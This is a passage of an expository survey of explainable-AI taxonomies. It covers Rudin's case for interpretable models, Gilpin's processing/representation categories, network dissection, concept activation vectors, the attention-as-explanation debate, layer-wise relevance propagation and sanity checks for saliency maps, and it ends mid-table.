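The post-hoc half of the tree would hardly be necessary if transparent models always performed as well as black boxes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability. She argues that when data are structured and the features are meaningful, complex models often do no better than simple ones. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again, and their most accurate models were sparse.

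Rudin also gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. It relies on more than 130 factors, but she reports that three rules based on age and past crimes are just as accurate. She adds that if clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, more than half of the COMPAS forms will contain a mistake (73% for 130 independent entries).

Rudin also objects to post-hoc explanation itself. A perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary. An imperfect one will sometimes mislead, and even a close imitation may use different features. A surrogate for a model that predicts arrests could rely on race when the original uses only age and criminal history, since all three are correlated. Experiments by Mairhöfer and colleagues support the general point about surrogates. The argument has less force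 against methods such as integrated gradients, which compute a defined quantity from the model and aren't meant to reproduce it.

She is particularly critical of a widely copied diagram from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises. The curve was not based on any data, and its axes had no units.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues agree with Rudin that complex models are not necessarily more accurate, especially when the data are well structured and the features are good. But they maintain that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability does appear when the function is complex and there are enough varied data to learn it. Explanation methods might then reduce the loss of interpretability. They illustrate this with a curve much like DARPA's, which they describe as tentative.

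The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often their conditions hold. Rudin wrote that she had not yet seen a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box, but allowed that one could exist. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) also concedes that there is almost always a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, especially for extremely small models. This trade-off matters for simulatability, which limits a model's size.

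Rudin's case is strongest for tables of meaningful features, where people commonly use random forests and boosted trees. It therefore counts against the shallow branch of the taxonomy more than the deep one. A bank that can replace its random forest with a few rules while losing little accuracy does not need TreeSHAP. For images, Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains, and she proposes building interpretable parts into the networks rather than going back to simpler models.

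The old assumption that models explainable by design are less accurate persists in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): What We Know and What Is Left to Attain Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Ali, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2023), which shares three authors with the 2019 survey. However, the newer paper replaces the survey's tree with four axes: explaining the data, explaining the model, post-hoc explanation, and assessing explanations.

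### What the deep branch adds

The branch for deep networks mostly repeats the six kinds. The only new category it names is architecture modification, which means changing a network to make it easier to understand. For example, one team changed the training of a convolutional network so that each high-level filter learned to respond to a specific part of an object. Such a network is at least partly explainable by design, so the category fits poorly among post-hoc methods.

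The balance between the kinds of explanation differs from that in the shallow branch. Researchers had found several ways to simplify networks with one hidden layer but very few for networks with more than one. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues report that feature relevance became more popular as networks grew deeper.

Dividing deep networks by architecture also separates methods that belong together. Layer-wise relevance propagation appears under convolutional networks and again under recurrent ones, because researchers extended it to them with a rule for connections that multiply signals. Each new architecture would need its own branch. The 2019 survey mentions transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, only briefly among hybrid methods, with examples from music and image captions.

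In discussing convolutional networks, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues draw a distinction that the six kinds lack. Some methods trace an output back to the parts of the input that mattered, while others investigate what the intermediate layers respond to in general. The tree puts examples of both under visual explanation and separates them only at its lowest level. It places Mahendran and Vedaldi's image reconstructions, which Guidotti and colleagues had listed under transparent design, next to heatmaps. This is an improvement, but it classifies a discovery about a network's internals by its presentation as a picture. Finding the unit that tracked sentiment in Radford's text network would be the same kind of discovery without a picture. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' separate taxonomy for deep networks makes the distinction directly, using Gilpin and colleagues' categories.

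## Gilpin's categories for deep networks

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues take their second taxonomy from Gilpin and colleagues, who sort methods by what they explain about a deep network. Some methods explain the network's **processing**, or why a particular input leads to a particular output. Others explain its **representation**, or what information the network contains. The third category consists of **explanation-producing** networks, which are designed to be easier to explain.

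Gilpin and colleagues compare the first category, explanations of processing, to a computer program's execution trace, and the second, explanations of representation, to its data structures. An execution trace lists the steps the program took on one run, while data structures are the forms in which it stores information, such as a table of customers. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a horse behind a fence "zebra". A processing explanation might highlight the fence, and a representation explanation might show that one of the network's units responds to any stripes, whether on animals, fences or shirts. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues add that people looking for the cause of a failure can choose between the two kinds of explanation much as programmers do when they debug.

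### Interpretability and completeness

Gilpin and colleagues judge every explanation by its interpretability and completeness. An explanation is interpretable if people can understand it. It is more complete if it describes the network more accurately and lets people anticipate the network's behavior in more situations. A list of every parameter and operation would be perfectly complete, but nobody could make sense of it. A LIME explanation that lists three words is easy to read but reveals almost nothing about how the model treats other texts.

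In this trade-off, the model stays the same and only the description of it gets simpler. Rudin disputes a different trade-off, between how understandable a model is and how well it predicts. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues conflate the two. They cite Gilpin and colleagues for a trade-off between interpretability and "accuracy", but then explain it as one between the simplicity of a description and its exhaustiveness.

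### Processing

A processing explanation has to leave out most of a network's operations. It can replace the network with a surrogate, such as LIME's linear model or a decision tree, or it can highlight the part of the input that mattered most.

DeepRED is one of the few methods that turn a network with several hidden layers into decision trees. It describes the units in each layer by thresholds on the units in the layer before, so an intermediate rule might be "zebra if unit 4 is above 0.6 and unit 9 is below 0.2". It then merges the rules until they use only the network's inputs, and it prunes unnecessary inputs. The trees match the network closely, but they can be very large, and building them takes a lot of time and memory.

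Decompositional methods, such as DeepRED, work through a network's individual units, while pedagogical methods, such as Trepan, only query the network. Gilpin and colleagues classify both as explanations of processing, although DeepRED's intermediate rules also describe what makes each hidden unit active. Stopping before DeepRED merges those rules would give an explanation of the representation.

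The simplest way to make a salience map, or heatmap, is to cover one patch of an image at a time and record how the output changes. Computing the gradient is faster. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation are attempts to capture what a plain gradient misses.

Gilpin and colleagues later describe processing explanations as "admittedly non-representative of the underlying decision processes" and say that these explanations serve to build trust. This description fits a surrogate model, which may reach the same outputs through a different computation, but not a gradient, which is a property of the network itself.

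### Representation by layer and by unit

A deep network's representation is easier to study than its processing. ResNet performs billions of operations, but in only about 100 layers, each with between 64 and 2,048 channels of information per pixel.

Researchers can test what information a whole layer contains by reusing its output for a different problem. Gilpin and colleagues cite work by Razavian, who fed the output of an internal layer from an object-classification network to simple models such as support vector machines. These models could tell bird species apart and recognise scenes, and they beat the best existing systems. The layer must therefore contain information about bird species and scenes, but the test doesn't show that the original network uses this information for its own task.

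Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, went down to single units. They wanted to know whether the units of image networks match concepts that people have words for, so they assembled a large set of images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. They then tested each unit against 1,197 concepts:

1. Run every image through the network and record where the unit is active.
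2. Set a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all image locations.
3. Compare the region above the threshold with the region labelled as the concept.

The score for unit $k$ and concept $c$ is the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area, summed over the images:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the region of image $x$ that the unit selects, and $L_c(x)$ is the labelled region. Suppose a unit selects 2,000 pixels in total, lamps cover 3,000, and 400 pixels are in both regions. The score is 400/4,600, or about 0.09. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its score is above 0.04, so this one counts as a lamp detector.

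The threshold is lenient. An overlap of 200 pixels would also pass, although 90% of the pixels the unit selected would then be outside any lamp. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. They also asked people to check the labels for one network. In its last convolutional layer, raters found 71% of the automatic labels descriptive, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because the image set had too few names for simple colours and textures. A unit that responds to a concept missing from the set can't score well, even if people can easily recognise the concept.

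Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units have any special status. If one unit responds to lamps and another to beds, someone could replace them with two units that respond to mixtures of lamps and beds, then adjust the next layer to undo the mixing. The network's outputs would stay the same, but neither unit would match a single concept. When the team applied a random rotation of this kind to all 256 units in a layer, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer follow-up, also reports that units are much easier to interpret than one would expect if all directions in a layer were equally interpretable.

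The experiment is good evidence that training tends to align some concepts with single units. It also produces two networks that no method that examines only inputs and outputs could distinguish.

### Concept activation vectors

The rotated network hasn't lost its information about lamps. The information now lies along a direction that combines many units, so a method that examines one unit at a time misses it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, search for such directions, which they call concept activation vectors (CAVs). To find one for stripes, an analyst would do the following:

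1. Collect some images of striped things and some random images. In one case, 30 images per concept were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations.
4. Take the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped images.

The vector shows where the layer holds information about stripes. To see whether stripes affect the output "zebra", the analyst calculates how the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly along the vector:

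$$S(x)=\nabla h\bigl(a(x)\bigr)\cdot v$$

Here $a(x)$ is the layer's activations for image $x$, $h$ is the zebra score as a function of those activations, and $v$ is the stripes vector, scaled to length 1. In a layer with only two units, $v$ might be $(0.8, 0.6)$. If the gradient for one zebra photograph is $(3,-1)$, then $S=2.4-0.6=1.8$, so more stripes would raise the zebra score. If the gradient for another photograph is $(-1,0.5)$, then $S=-0.5$, so more stripes would lower the score.

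The concept's score for the whole class is the share of the class's images for which $S$ is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X:S(x)>0\}|}{|X|}$$

If moving along the stripes direction raises the zebra score for 80 of 100 zebra images, the result is 0.8, whether the increases are tiny or large.

Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector, so a score of 0.8 could be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images, and reject the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This check removed a misleading result in which dots had appeared important for zebras.

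The researchers tested the method on networks for which they could check its answers. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption in each picture, and varied how often the caption was correct. A network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both, so they measured its accuracy on pictures without captions to find out which. The concept scores closely followed these results for cabs and cucumbers.

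Salience maps did much worse. Fifty people looked at maps made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The comparison wasn't quite even, because people had to interpret the maps, while the researchers compared the concept scores with the right answer directly and knew in advance which two concepts to test.

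Having to name the concept first is generally a limitation, but it suits experts who already have one in mind. In a network that graded diabetic eye disease, the scores showed that a type of aneurysm typical of a later stage influenced the "mild" grade. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and the doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell it to give the aneurysms less weight.

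Gilpin and colleagues classify the whole method under representation. That category fits the vector, but the score measures how a concept affects an output, which is part of processing.

### Networks that produce explanations

The third category includes disentangled representations, in which each dimension stands for one independent factor. In a network for faces, one dimension might control the pose and another the lighting. Designers encourage this separation through training, and they can check the result on artificial images whose factors they chose.

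Other networks generate explanations in words. They learn from explanations written by people and add a "because" sentence to their answers. In one system that answers questions about pictures, the generator writes its explanation after the network has chosen an answer, so the explanation may sound reasonable regardless of how the network reached that answer. Gilpin and colleagues note that when an explanation is strange, the problem could be in either the decision or the generator.

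The same difficulty affects today's language models, including the chains of thought they write before answering. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's reliance on spurious correlations. It also reports that faithfulness tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results, so researchers still have no settled way to validate explanations.

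One clear advantage of building explainability into a network is that the designer can train it on the kinds of alterations used to test its explanations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes two conditions for a faithful feature attribution. The scores must predict what happens when someone alters the input or the model's internal state, and training must have prepared the model for that kind of alteration. The deletion test on chest X-rays can fail the second condition because its altered images are unlike the training data. Someone explaining a finished network can't add such images to its training.

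### The dispute over attention

Attention is the most contested entry in the third category. In a simple network for film reviews, an attention mechanism gives each word a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The network then bases its verdict on the weighted sum

$$o=\sum_j\alpha_j v_j$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the weight of word $j$ and $v_j$ is the network's internal vector for it. It is tempting to read the weights as a list of the words that mattered.

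Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that this reading is mistaken. If the weights explained the output, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them substantially should change the output. Neither held consistently for the recurrent networks they tested. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For one negative review, the network put most weight on "waste", but Jain and Wallace found weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the prediction at 0.01.

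Agreement was much higher (about 0.65) in a simpler network that processed each word separately. A likely reason is that a recurrent network's vector for "was" also contains information about surrounding words such as "waste", so a weight on "was" may partly be a weight on those words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding about correlations but not the argument from alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for one review at a time without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also held that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so an alternative explanation doesn't refute it.

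Their experiments support part of this reply. On one set of news articles, a network forced to weight all words equally scored 0.960, almost the same as the 0.964 it scored with learned attention. Researchers learn very little from changing the weights on such a task, since the network hardly needs them. They then managed to train whole networks to give similar predictions with different attention, but the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found.

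They then used the weights from each network to guide a simpler model that read words one at a time. On film reviews, the simple model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights clearly contain information about which words matter for judging a review. But a word can matter for the task even if this network didn't rely on it, so the experiment doesn't establish that the weights are faithful.

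*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone would use attention as an explanation when saliency methods exist. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) described the debate over attention as unlikely to end soon, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

Research on language models has since given a clearer account of what the weights leave out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how much each token (a word or part of one) contributes to the output of an attention layer:

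$$c_j=\alpha_j\,\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o\rVert}\,\cos(o,v_j)$$

A token's contribution to the output depends on its attention weight, the size of its vector and how closely that vector's direction matches the output's. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.9 and the vector $(0.1,0)$, while another has a weight of 0.1 and the vector $(0,5)$. The output is $(0.09,0.5)$. The first token gets 90% of the attention but contributes only about 3% of the output.

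Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared four measures of importance by removing tokens from the attention layers of four language models and recording how much worse the models predicted text. Raw attention weights were the least reliable measure. Accounting for the size of the vectors helped, and adding their direction helped further.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example of how little attention weights can reveal. When language models used a word they had been told to avoid, their average attention to its mention in the instruction was 0.011, compared with 0.012 when they avoided it. The paper treats attention as a signal of where information is routed, which does not necessarily show whether the model uses that information.

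*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes whether attention weights explain a model's output as contested, and notes that most earlier studies concerned classifiers rather than models that generate text. Researchers continue to use attention in explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) treats it as a partial explanation of which sentences in a legal case matter, and checks this by removing the sentences with the highest weights. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes a method that combines attention weights with gradients. Both approaches are more defensible than showing the raw weights alone.

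Attention would fit poorly among explanation-producing networks even if its weights were perfectly faithful. Gilpin and colleagues acknowledge that networks don't learn attention for the sake of explanation. Transformers use it because it improves their performance. If having attention is enough to qualify, every transformer language model is an explanation-producing network, and the category no longer separates models designed to be easier to explain from other models.

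### Matching tests to categories

Gilpin and colleagues matched their categories to four kinds of evaluation.

| Category | Suggested evaluations |
|---|---|
| Processing | Completeness compared with the model, completeness on a substitute task |
| Representation | Completeness on a substitute task, detection of biased models |
| Explanation-producing | Human evaluation, detection of biased models |

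Completeness compared with the model is fidelity. This measure suits surrogates but not salience maps, which need a substitute task. A researcher can cover parts of the image one by one and check whether the map highlights the parts that changed the output most when covered. This is a reasonable test of sensitivity, but covering parts of an image is itself one of the salience methods on Gilpin's list, so the test partly measures whether two methods agree. For representations, the substitute task might be recognising bird species from a layer's output. The caption experiment is an example of detecting biased models.

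The paper's table matches human evaluation only with explanation-producing networks. This is too narrow, because the radiologists who worked with heatmaps were evaluating a processing explanation. According to the paper's text, which is more flexible than the table, people can also test completeness by trying to predict a model's behaviour.

Representation was the smallest category in 2018, with nine works cited in the review, compared with 27 on processing and 19 on explanation-producing networks. Gilpin and colleagues attribute this largely to the difficulty of evaluation. User studies don't always make sense for a hidden layer, and it is hard to measure how adding or removing a representation affects performance. This explanation is plausible, but network dissection and concept activation vectors already had numerical tests by then. The field was also young, and work on sparse autoencoders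 and circuit analysis has since made the category much larger.

Gilpin's table of methods wrongly lists "human evaluation" under explanation-producing networks, although it is a way of testing explanations rather than producing them. The table also lists "scripted conversations", which the review never describes, and omits generated explanations, which it does describe. Replacing "human evaluation" and "scripted conversations" with generated explanations would correct the table.

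### How Barredo Arrieta and colleagues used the categories

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues compared their second tree, for deep learning, with their first, general one. Some methods that were apart in the first tree were grouped together in the second, and others were separated.

| Methods | Place in the general tree | Place in the deep-learning tree |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient maps (Simonyan and colleagues) | Feature relevance, convolutional networks | Salience mapping |
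| Relevance propagation for text (Arras and colleagues) | Feature relevance, recurrent networks | Salience mapping |
| RxREN, a rule-extraction method | Simplification, multilayer networks | Decision trees, under processing |
| Concept activation vectors | Simplification, multilayer networks | Representation vectors |

The first two merge because both methods score the parts of an input, and the second tree doesn't divide networks by architecture.

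RxREN and concept activation vectors fall into different categories because they explain different things. RxREN produces rules that imitate the network's decisions. The concept method trains a simple linear model to separate striped images from random ones, not to imitate the network. The general tree therefore misclassifies the concept method as simplification, and the second tree corrects this.

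The second tree also has faults. Gilpin and colleagues discuss RxREN under rule extraction and mention it under decision trees only because DeepRED uses it for pruning. The tree also sorts papers, which can contain more than one method. For example, Simonyan and colleagues introduced gradient maps and generated images that maximise a class score in the same paper, which Gilpin and colleagues also cite for visualising units.

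LIME does better in the second tree. It sits there as a linear surrogate under processing, with no second entry under "local explanation".

### Which categories were new

Much of Gilpin and colleagues' scheme overlaps with that of Guidotti and colleagues, whose survey appeared earlier in 2018. Surrogates and extracted rules correspond to explaining a model or an outcome in the earlier survey, and salience maps correspond to saliency masks and sensitivity analysis. Gilpin and colleagues say their own classification is coarser.

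Gilpin and colleagues treated layers, units and directions as separate things to explain. The earlier survey had no category for layers or directions, and its "neuron activation" covered units only in part.

Shallow models created much less need to work out what a model's internal parts represent. Every test in an ordinary decision tree refers to an input feature, such as income, so even a random forest is made of parts that a person can read one at a time. A hidden unit has no such label, so someone has to find out what it responds to. The same is true of a direction in a layer's activation space, and each layer has infinitely many directions.

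The category of explanation-producing networks was less new, since Guidotti and colleagues had a category for transparent design and Ras and colleagues had one for intrinsic methods. But people can understand a transparent model as a whole, whereas a network that uses attention or generates a "because" sentence is still a black box with one readable part. A taxonomy for deep learning needed a category for such networks, as long as people don't mistake the readable part for an explanation of the rest.

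The scheme leaves a gap between its first two categories. A salience map connects inputs to outputs, and network dissection describes what a unit responds to, but neither shows how the network combines a unit for stripes with a unit for legs to produce the label "zebra".

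## The field guide's three kinds of deep-learning method

*Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) is a field guide for newcomers. It sorts methods by technique, whereas Gilpin and colleagues sorted them by what they explain about a deep network. Two of the guide's four authors also wrote the 2018 chapter that divided users into six types. The guide covers methods that people often use or that introduced ideas later work builds on, and it divides them into three kinds with two branches each.

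| Kind | Branch | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Visualization: highlights what in an input strongly influenced the output | Backpropagation-based | Passes a signal from the output back through the layers |
| | Perturbation-based | Alters the input and compares the outputs |
| Distillation: trains a readable model to imitate the network | Local approximation | Imitates the network on a small set of similar inputs |
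| | Model translation | Imitates it across a whole dataset |
| Intrinsic: makes the explanation part of the network | Attention | Weights the parts of the input |
| | Joint training | Trains the network to predict and explain together |

### Relevance propagation and activation maximization

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a backpropagation-based method. Unlike a gradient, it divides up the output that the network actually produced. It starts with the whole output value as "relevance" and hands it back layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to what that unit contributed. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) gives one version of the rule:

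$$r_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}+b_j+\epsilon\,s_j}\;r_j$$

Here $r_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, $b_j$ is its bias, and $z_{ij}$ is its input from unit $i$ in the layer below (unit $i$'s activation times the connection weight). The small constant $\epsilon$, with a sign $s_j$ that matches the rest of the denominator, prevents division by zero.

Suppose a network has inputs $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$ and two hidden units that compute $x_1+x_2=3$ and $x_1-x_2=1$. The output is twice the first unit plus the second, or 7. LRP assigns 6 of the 7 to the first unit and 1 to the second. The first unit received 2 from $x_1$ and 1 from $x_2$, so its 6 splits into 4 and 2. The second received 2 and −1, so its 1 splits into 2 and −1. The totals are 6 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, which add up to the output of 7.

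Multiplying each input by its gradient would give the same two scores. Ancona and colleagues showed that the two methods always agree if a network has only ReLU units and no biases. The field guide explains LRP through a different version, deep Taylor decomposition. Unlike the rule above, this version requires users to supply a reference input, which the guide warns may be difficult or impossible to find.

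Activation maximization is in the same branch, but it searches for an input that most strongly activates a chosen unit. Erhan and colleagues introduced the procedure in 2009. It computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, changes the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats. The search needs a constraint or penalty on the input, because otherwise the activation could grow without limit. For example, if a unit computes $3x_1+4x_2$ and the input must have length 1, the search ends at $(0.6,0.8)$, where the activation is 5.

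The result of activation maximization describes the unit, and Ras and colleagues acknowledge that the method "does not lend itself to explaining individual model predictions". It doesn't fit their own definition of visualization, because there is no given input to highlight. In Gilpin and colleagues' terms, LRP explains processing and activation maximization explains a representation. The field guide groups them because both work backwards through the network.

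The field guide leaves other methods for studying representations out of its taxonomy. Concept activation vectors appear in a later chapter on how networks learn, and probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a layer's activations, appear under debugging. A reader who wants to know what a layer represents would have to look in the taxonomy and both of these other places.

### One method from each of the other branches

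Covering an image one patch at a time can miss features that matter jointly. If a network can recognise a bird by either its beak or its wing, covering only one of them may barely change its output. Representation erasure, a perturbation-based method for text, avoids this problem by searching for the smallest set of words whose deletion changes the network's decision. This closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, for which the field guide has no branch.

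LIME, the guide's main example of local approximation, also covers up parts of the input, but it then fits a model to the results. Ras and colleagues suggest that practitioners can reuse one LIME model for a set of similar inputs, but admit that nothing guarantees how far its explanation extends, which is a good reason to check before reusing it. Anchors, a successor to LIME, addresses this with if–then rules. While a rule's conditions hold, changes to the other features should not affect the prediction.

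In one example of model translation, Hou and Zhou turned a recurrent network into a finite state automaton, a diagram of states connected by arrows. The network's hidden states tend to form clusters. Each cluster becomes a state in the automaton, and each new word moves the automaton along an arrow. A person can follow this by hand, but the method works only for networks that choose between two classes. It fits the definition of distillation only loosely, because it uses the network's hidden states as well as its inputs and outputs.

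Whether attention weights explain anything is disputed, as Jain and Wallace's experiments showed. Joint training adds a second task to the network's training:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Bigl[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(y_n,y'_n)+\mathcal{L}(e_n,e'_n)\Bigr]$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises poor explanations, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. This kind of method includes networks that learn to write "because" sentences, though these explanations may not match how the networks reached their predictions.

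A prototype network avoids this problem. Li and colleagues built one in 2018 that compresses an image, measures its distance from a set of learned prototypes, and classifies it by a weighted sum of those distances. A decoder turns each prototype into a picture. Because the prototypes are part of the calculation, the explanation can't differ from it. However, the part of the network that compresses the image is still a black box.

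### What changed after 2018

In a 2018 chapter, Ras and colleagues divided explanation methods into rule extraction, attribution and intrinsic methods. The field guide renames attribution "visualization", a name the chapter had mentioned as an alternative. It broadens rule extraction into distillation, which also includes linear models, graphs and automata. It also replaces the chapter's subdivision of rule extraction, by whether a method uses the network's internals, with one between local and global imitation.

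The field guide classifies some methods differently from the chapter. It moves a 2010 method by Baehrens and colleagues from attribution to distillation. The chapter cited one 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues under rule extraction and another under attribution, and the guide puts both under local approximation. Adversarial examples and influence functions, which the chapter classed as attribution, are not in the new taxonomy.

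The definition of intrinsic methods changed most. In the 2018 chapter, they did "not explicitly explain anything by themselves" but made a network's internals tidier, so that attribution methods gave better results. In the field guide, an intrinsic method has to provide its own explanation. Only one of the eight works the chapter cited as intrinsic is still in that category, a video-captioning network whose training ties hidden units to concepts from human descriptions. The new definition is clearer, since a module that only helps another method is hard to compare with one that produces explanations.

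### How other surveys adapted the scheme

*Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) is about classifiers that must handle types of image absent from their training data. It uses the three kinds of method and the split between backpropagation and perturbation, whereas other surveys used more categories.

*Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* reviews more than 300 brain-imaging studies. It adds counterfactual explanations and influence functions to the field guide's taxonomy. Influence functions trace a prediction to training examples, and the review's authors knew of no brain-imaging study that had used them. The review also adds a third intrinsic branch, for networks made of black-box modules whose interactions people can follow. It defines an explanation as a map of the same shape as the input, which excludes activation maximization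 from visualization. It mentions such techniques only in passing, outside its categories.

*A Review on Explainability in Multimodal Deep Neural Nets* (2021), which covers networks that combine images, text and other data, adds the familiar distinctions between local and global methods and between model-agnostic and model-specific ones. It lists LIME under both perturbation and distillation. The neuroimaging survey discusses placing LIME under both but puts it under distillation, because LIME trains a separate model. The multimodal review also mistakenly describes influence functions as showing the influence of each feature.

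### Mechanism or output format

"Visualization" describes an output format more than a mechanism. LRP and occlusion produce a number for each part of the input, which someone then turns into a colour. For a loan form, the same procedures would produce a list of numbers. LIME's scores, attention weights and prototypes can also be shown as pictures, but the field guide puts them in other categories. It separates occlusion from distillation partly by saying that occlusion methods aim to make heatmaps.

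The two branches do name mechanisms, and they would work just as well without the heading above them. If they need a heading, the 2018 name was better. The multimodal review puts visualization under feature attribution, and *A Survey on State-of-the-art Deep Learning Applications and Challenges* (2024) gives "feature attribution" in brackets as the meaning of visualization. That label would also have made it clear that activation maximization doesn't fit, since it doesn't attribute anything to input features.

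### Heatmaps that ignore the model

A heatmap that highlights the bird in a photograph looks right even if it doesn't reflect how the network recognised the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. In the model randomization test, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, from the output layer downwards, and compared the new heatmaps with the originals. In the data randomization test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a properly trained network. If a heatmap hardly changes, it can't help explain what the network learned.

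Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass. Its heatmaps stayed the same however many layers were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were given random weights, but the signs of the scores changed so much that their rank correlation with the originals dropped to about zero almost at once. The outline survives because the method multiplies the averaged gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline. In an image of a white digit on black, with a black baseline, every background pixel scores zero whatever the weights are. Anyone who looks only at the size of the scores will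 see a digit and may well mistake it for an explanation.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that these results depend on the task. A digit is the only object in its image, so a heatmap could reasonably highlight it for both a trained network and a random one. They built tasks where the correct heatmaps for the two networks would differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. Plain gradients did the same, so the test didn't favor them over guided backpropagation. The evidence is mostly example heatmaps on small artificial tasks, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation doesn't always ignore the model.

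Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test wrongly favors random noise, because it scores heatmaps by how much they change and noise changes the most. Two unrelated noise maps score near zero on SSIM, a standard measure of image similarity, so they pass easily. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps explain their good results.

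Randomizing only the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, a faithful heatmap should leave it unmarked both before and after the randomization. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than plain or integrated gradients. Several of them had helped to introduce LRP, and occlusion tests have their own weaknesses, but the objection about noise doesn't depend on their impartiality or on these tests.

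Researchers still use the model randomization test in 2026, but more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of these findings, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test only as a complementary diagnostic. *FedXCrop* (2026) applies the test to a network that detects crop diseases. Randomizing the final classifier reduced the correlation with the original heatmap to 0.39 for Grad-CAM but only to 0.75 for SmoothGrad. The paper concludes that low-level image structure determines much of SmoothGrad's heatmap.

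Whether a heatmap passes a randomization test can depend on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents an image classifier that produces its own heatmap, so the method belongs to the intrinsic kind. After full randomization, the heatmap's cosine similarity to the original was still 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Smooth maps with no negative values can have a high cosine similarity even if they peak in different places.

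*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the two tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for a given purpose. Given Yona and Greenfeld's results, "necessary" is too strong when the tests are run on a single task. A failure on one task is a reason to try the method on another where the trained and random networks ought to rely on different parts of the image.

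The same idea has been applied to methods that don't produce heatmaps. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used it to test sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's activations into features that people or other models can label. In many settings, features from transformers with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained transformers, so a high average score doesn't establish that the model learned the features.

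## Classifications by part of the network

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) deals almost entirely with methods for studying what happens inside a network, most of which the field guide's taxonomy leaves out. It reviews more than 300 works and sorts the methods first by the part of the network they explain, then by whether they are used during or after training.

| Part | During training | After training |
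|---|---|---|
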